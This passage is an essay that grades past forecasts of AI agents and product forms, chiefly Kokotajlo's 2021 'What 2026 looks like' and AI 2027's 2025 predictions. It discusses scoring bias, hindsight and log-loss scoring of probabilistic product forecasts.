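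Willison had forecast the opposite of Altman, that agents wouldn't happen in 2025, and he calls his forecast half right. The all-purpose assistant of science fiction didn't appear. But if an agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to reach a goal, then agents did arrive, especially for coding and search. Because there was no agreed definition of an agent, he and Altman could each claim to have been partly right.

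Newport's verdict was also soon outdated. OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people run on their own computers, began in November 2025 as one programmer's project, and by February it was so popular that Mac Minis were selling out around Silicon Valley. Its rise shows that a product form can go from failing to being popular within months, and that the successful version may come from outside the large companies. It doesn't show that OpenClaw could do an office job, because its early fans were enthusiasts.

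### Kokotajlo's forecast from 2021

The strongest evidence that people can forecast product form is *What 2026 looks like*, which Kokotajlo published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote a predicted history of 2022, then continued year by year to 2026, assuming each time that the earlier years had gone as he described. The table scores his main claims about how people would use the models.

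| Year | Forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Developers turn models into chatbots that people pay for | ChatGPT launched in November; its paid plan followed in February 2023 | Right |
| 2023 | Many new apps use the models, but most don't work yet | Broadly true, including of plugins | Right, but vague |
| 2024 | Growth in chatbot use slows because most interested people already have one | ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 100 million to 300 million between November 2023 and December 2024 | Wrong |
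| 2024 to 2026 | AI propaganda and censorship divide the internet into separate territories | No such division | Mostly wrong |
| 2025 | Developers run models for longer before they answer, instead of making them bigger | Reasoning models spread from late 2024 | Right |
| 2025 | Agents come from training language models on games such as Diplomacy | Developers used maths, coding and web research tasks | Wrong |
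| 2026 | Assistants do serious paid work | True of coding, less clear elsewhere | Mostly right |
| 2026 | AI companions play video games with their users | Not an important product | Wrong |

By this count, he was right or mostly right about four of the eight predictions. That is impressive for 2021, when few people expected any of them, though someone who divided the essay differently would get a different total.

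Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he arrived at his successful forecasts by repeatedly asking what the obvious next step would be. A model that predicts text can learn to hold a conversation, then to write notes to itself before answering, and then to use tools and work with other copies of itself. He thinks he was lucky to get the exact years right.

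He did worse at predicting how developers would take these steps and which uses would be popular. Meta's Diplomacy program, Cicero, appeared in 2022, three years earlier than he forecast, but coding agents weren't developed from it. He was wrong about game companions mostly because he hadn't done some arithmetic that he says he should have done at the time. Suppose a model uses 1,000 tokens to read each screenshot, reads two screenshots a second, and costs \$1 per million tokens. An hour of play then takes 7.2 million tokens and costs \$7.20, so a subscriber paying \$20 a month would use up the fee in less than three hours. Prices in 2021 were much higher, so he could have seen the problem from even a rough estimate.

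The essay also barely covers programming, which became the first large market for agents. Kokotajlo mentions building personal websites, but only as one of many skills an assistant might have. Copilot had come out as a preview about five weeks before he published.

### *AI 2027* on agents

Kokotajlo and his colleagues published new forecasts in *AI 2027* in April 2025. The table compares their forecasts of agents for mid-2025 with the outcome and with what was already on the market.

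| Forecast | Outcome | Already visible in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies advertise computer-using agents as personal assistants | Right | OpenAI's Operator |
| Few people use these assistants | Right | Not clear yet |
| Coding agents begin to transform programming | Right | Claude Code, six weeks old |
| Coding agents take instructions through office chat programs such as Slack | Mostly wrong | Devin, a coding agent |
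| Research agents search the web for half an hour | Right | OpenAI's Deep Research |
| The best agents cost hundreds of dollars a month | Right | ChatGPT Pro, at \$200 |

Five out of six is a high score, but most of these forecasts describe products that people could already buy. The best forecast was that coding agents would take off while personal assistants struggled. It correctly ranked two forms already on the market, and it was a real forecast because OpenAI's leaders had been promising personal assistants only three months earlier.

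*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own forecasts, acknowledges the miss on Slack and says coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than expected. It judges most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule, but puts progress on the numerical ones at about 65% of the predicted pace. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, because a phrase such as "begin to transform their professions" is true of almost any amount of change and is therefore harder to miss than a number.

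### How generous scoring inflates the record

Outside readers disagreed about the same forecasts. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) found in July 2025 that agents were behind schedule. One of the scenario's authors mostly agreed, but replied that a figure for "mid 2025" referred to the end of August. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that essentially every August forecast had come true by the end of September, though it called these forecasts the easiest to verify. The two checks were a few months apart, so part of the disagreement may be real progress. But a reader who took "mid 2025" to mean June would have counted some forecasts as failed while the authors still considered them open.

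Loose matching is a bigger problem, because someone who accepts loose matches could find support for nearly any scenario. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) admits that it is hard to measure the accuracy of a story, then lists parallels between the scenario and real events. In the scenario, an AI company sidelines or fires some employees in 2027 for sympathising with AI safety. FutureSearch compares this to February 2026, when the US defence secretary declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Both involve politics and AI safety, but the first is a company disciplining its staff and the second is a government punishing a company.

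Detailed stories face an opposite problem, because critics can always find something wrong in them. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says that specific claims are more useful to think with but less likely to come true than vague ones. If a story makes ten independent claims, each with a 70% chance of being right, on average seven will be right, but the chance that all ten are right is under 3%. A fair judge should count how many claims were right and give more credit for those that seemed unlikely at the time.

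Hindsight also affects which forecasts people remember. If 30 people had written scenarios in 2021 and each had a 5% chance of doing this well by luck, the chance that at least one did would be 79%. Kokotajlo wrote that he knew of no similarly detailed scenario that he found clearly more plausible, and he challenged later critics to show a more accurate one that they had written in 2021. But without a count of the scenarios people wrote at the time, it is hard to say how much of his success was luck.

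### What a forecaster can say

People who reasoned from what models could already do foresaw the broad moves from text prediction to conversation, to longer reasoning, and to agents. They were much worse at predicting the specific product, its interface and how many people would use it.

The safest part of a forecast is the estimate of whether a form would be fast, cheap and reliable enough for its users, as in the arithmetic for game companions. Such estimates rule out some forms and show how much a price or an error rate would have to fall before others became practical. They don't show which of the remaining forms people will like.

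For those, the forecaster can give a list of candidates with probabilities. The question needs a date and a test, such as which form will bring in the most revenue from automatic invoice checking in two years' time. An illustrative answer might be:

| Form | Probability |
|---|---|
| A feature inside existing accounting software | 45% |
| A separate agent | 25% |
| A programming interface | 15% |
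| A chatbot | 5% |
| Something else | 10% |

The forecaster could defend the highest figure by noting that firms already keep their invoices in accounting software. "Something else" should get a meaningful share because products such as OpenClaw can appear unexpectedly.

A judge can score this list like a language model's prediction of the next token, by taking the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. If accounting software wins, the forecaster's penalty is 0.80, while a rival who put 90% on the separate agent and 2.5% on each of the others would get a penalty of 3.69. If the agent wins, the rival's penalty is 0.11 and the forecaster's is 1.39. A single question can't show which of them is the better forecaster, but a few dozen could.

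The list of possible forms also needs frequent revision, because rivals quickly copy a successful one. Claude Code came out in February 2025, and by the end of that year OpenAI and Google also had coding agents for the terminal. A forecaster who gave such tools a 5% chance in January could have raised it sharply by the summer, when Claude Code's sales were growing fast, and still been ahead of most of the market.
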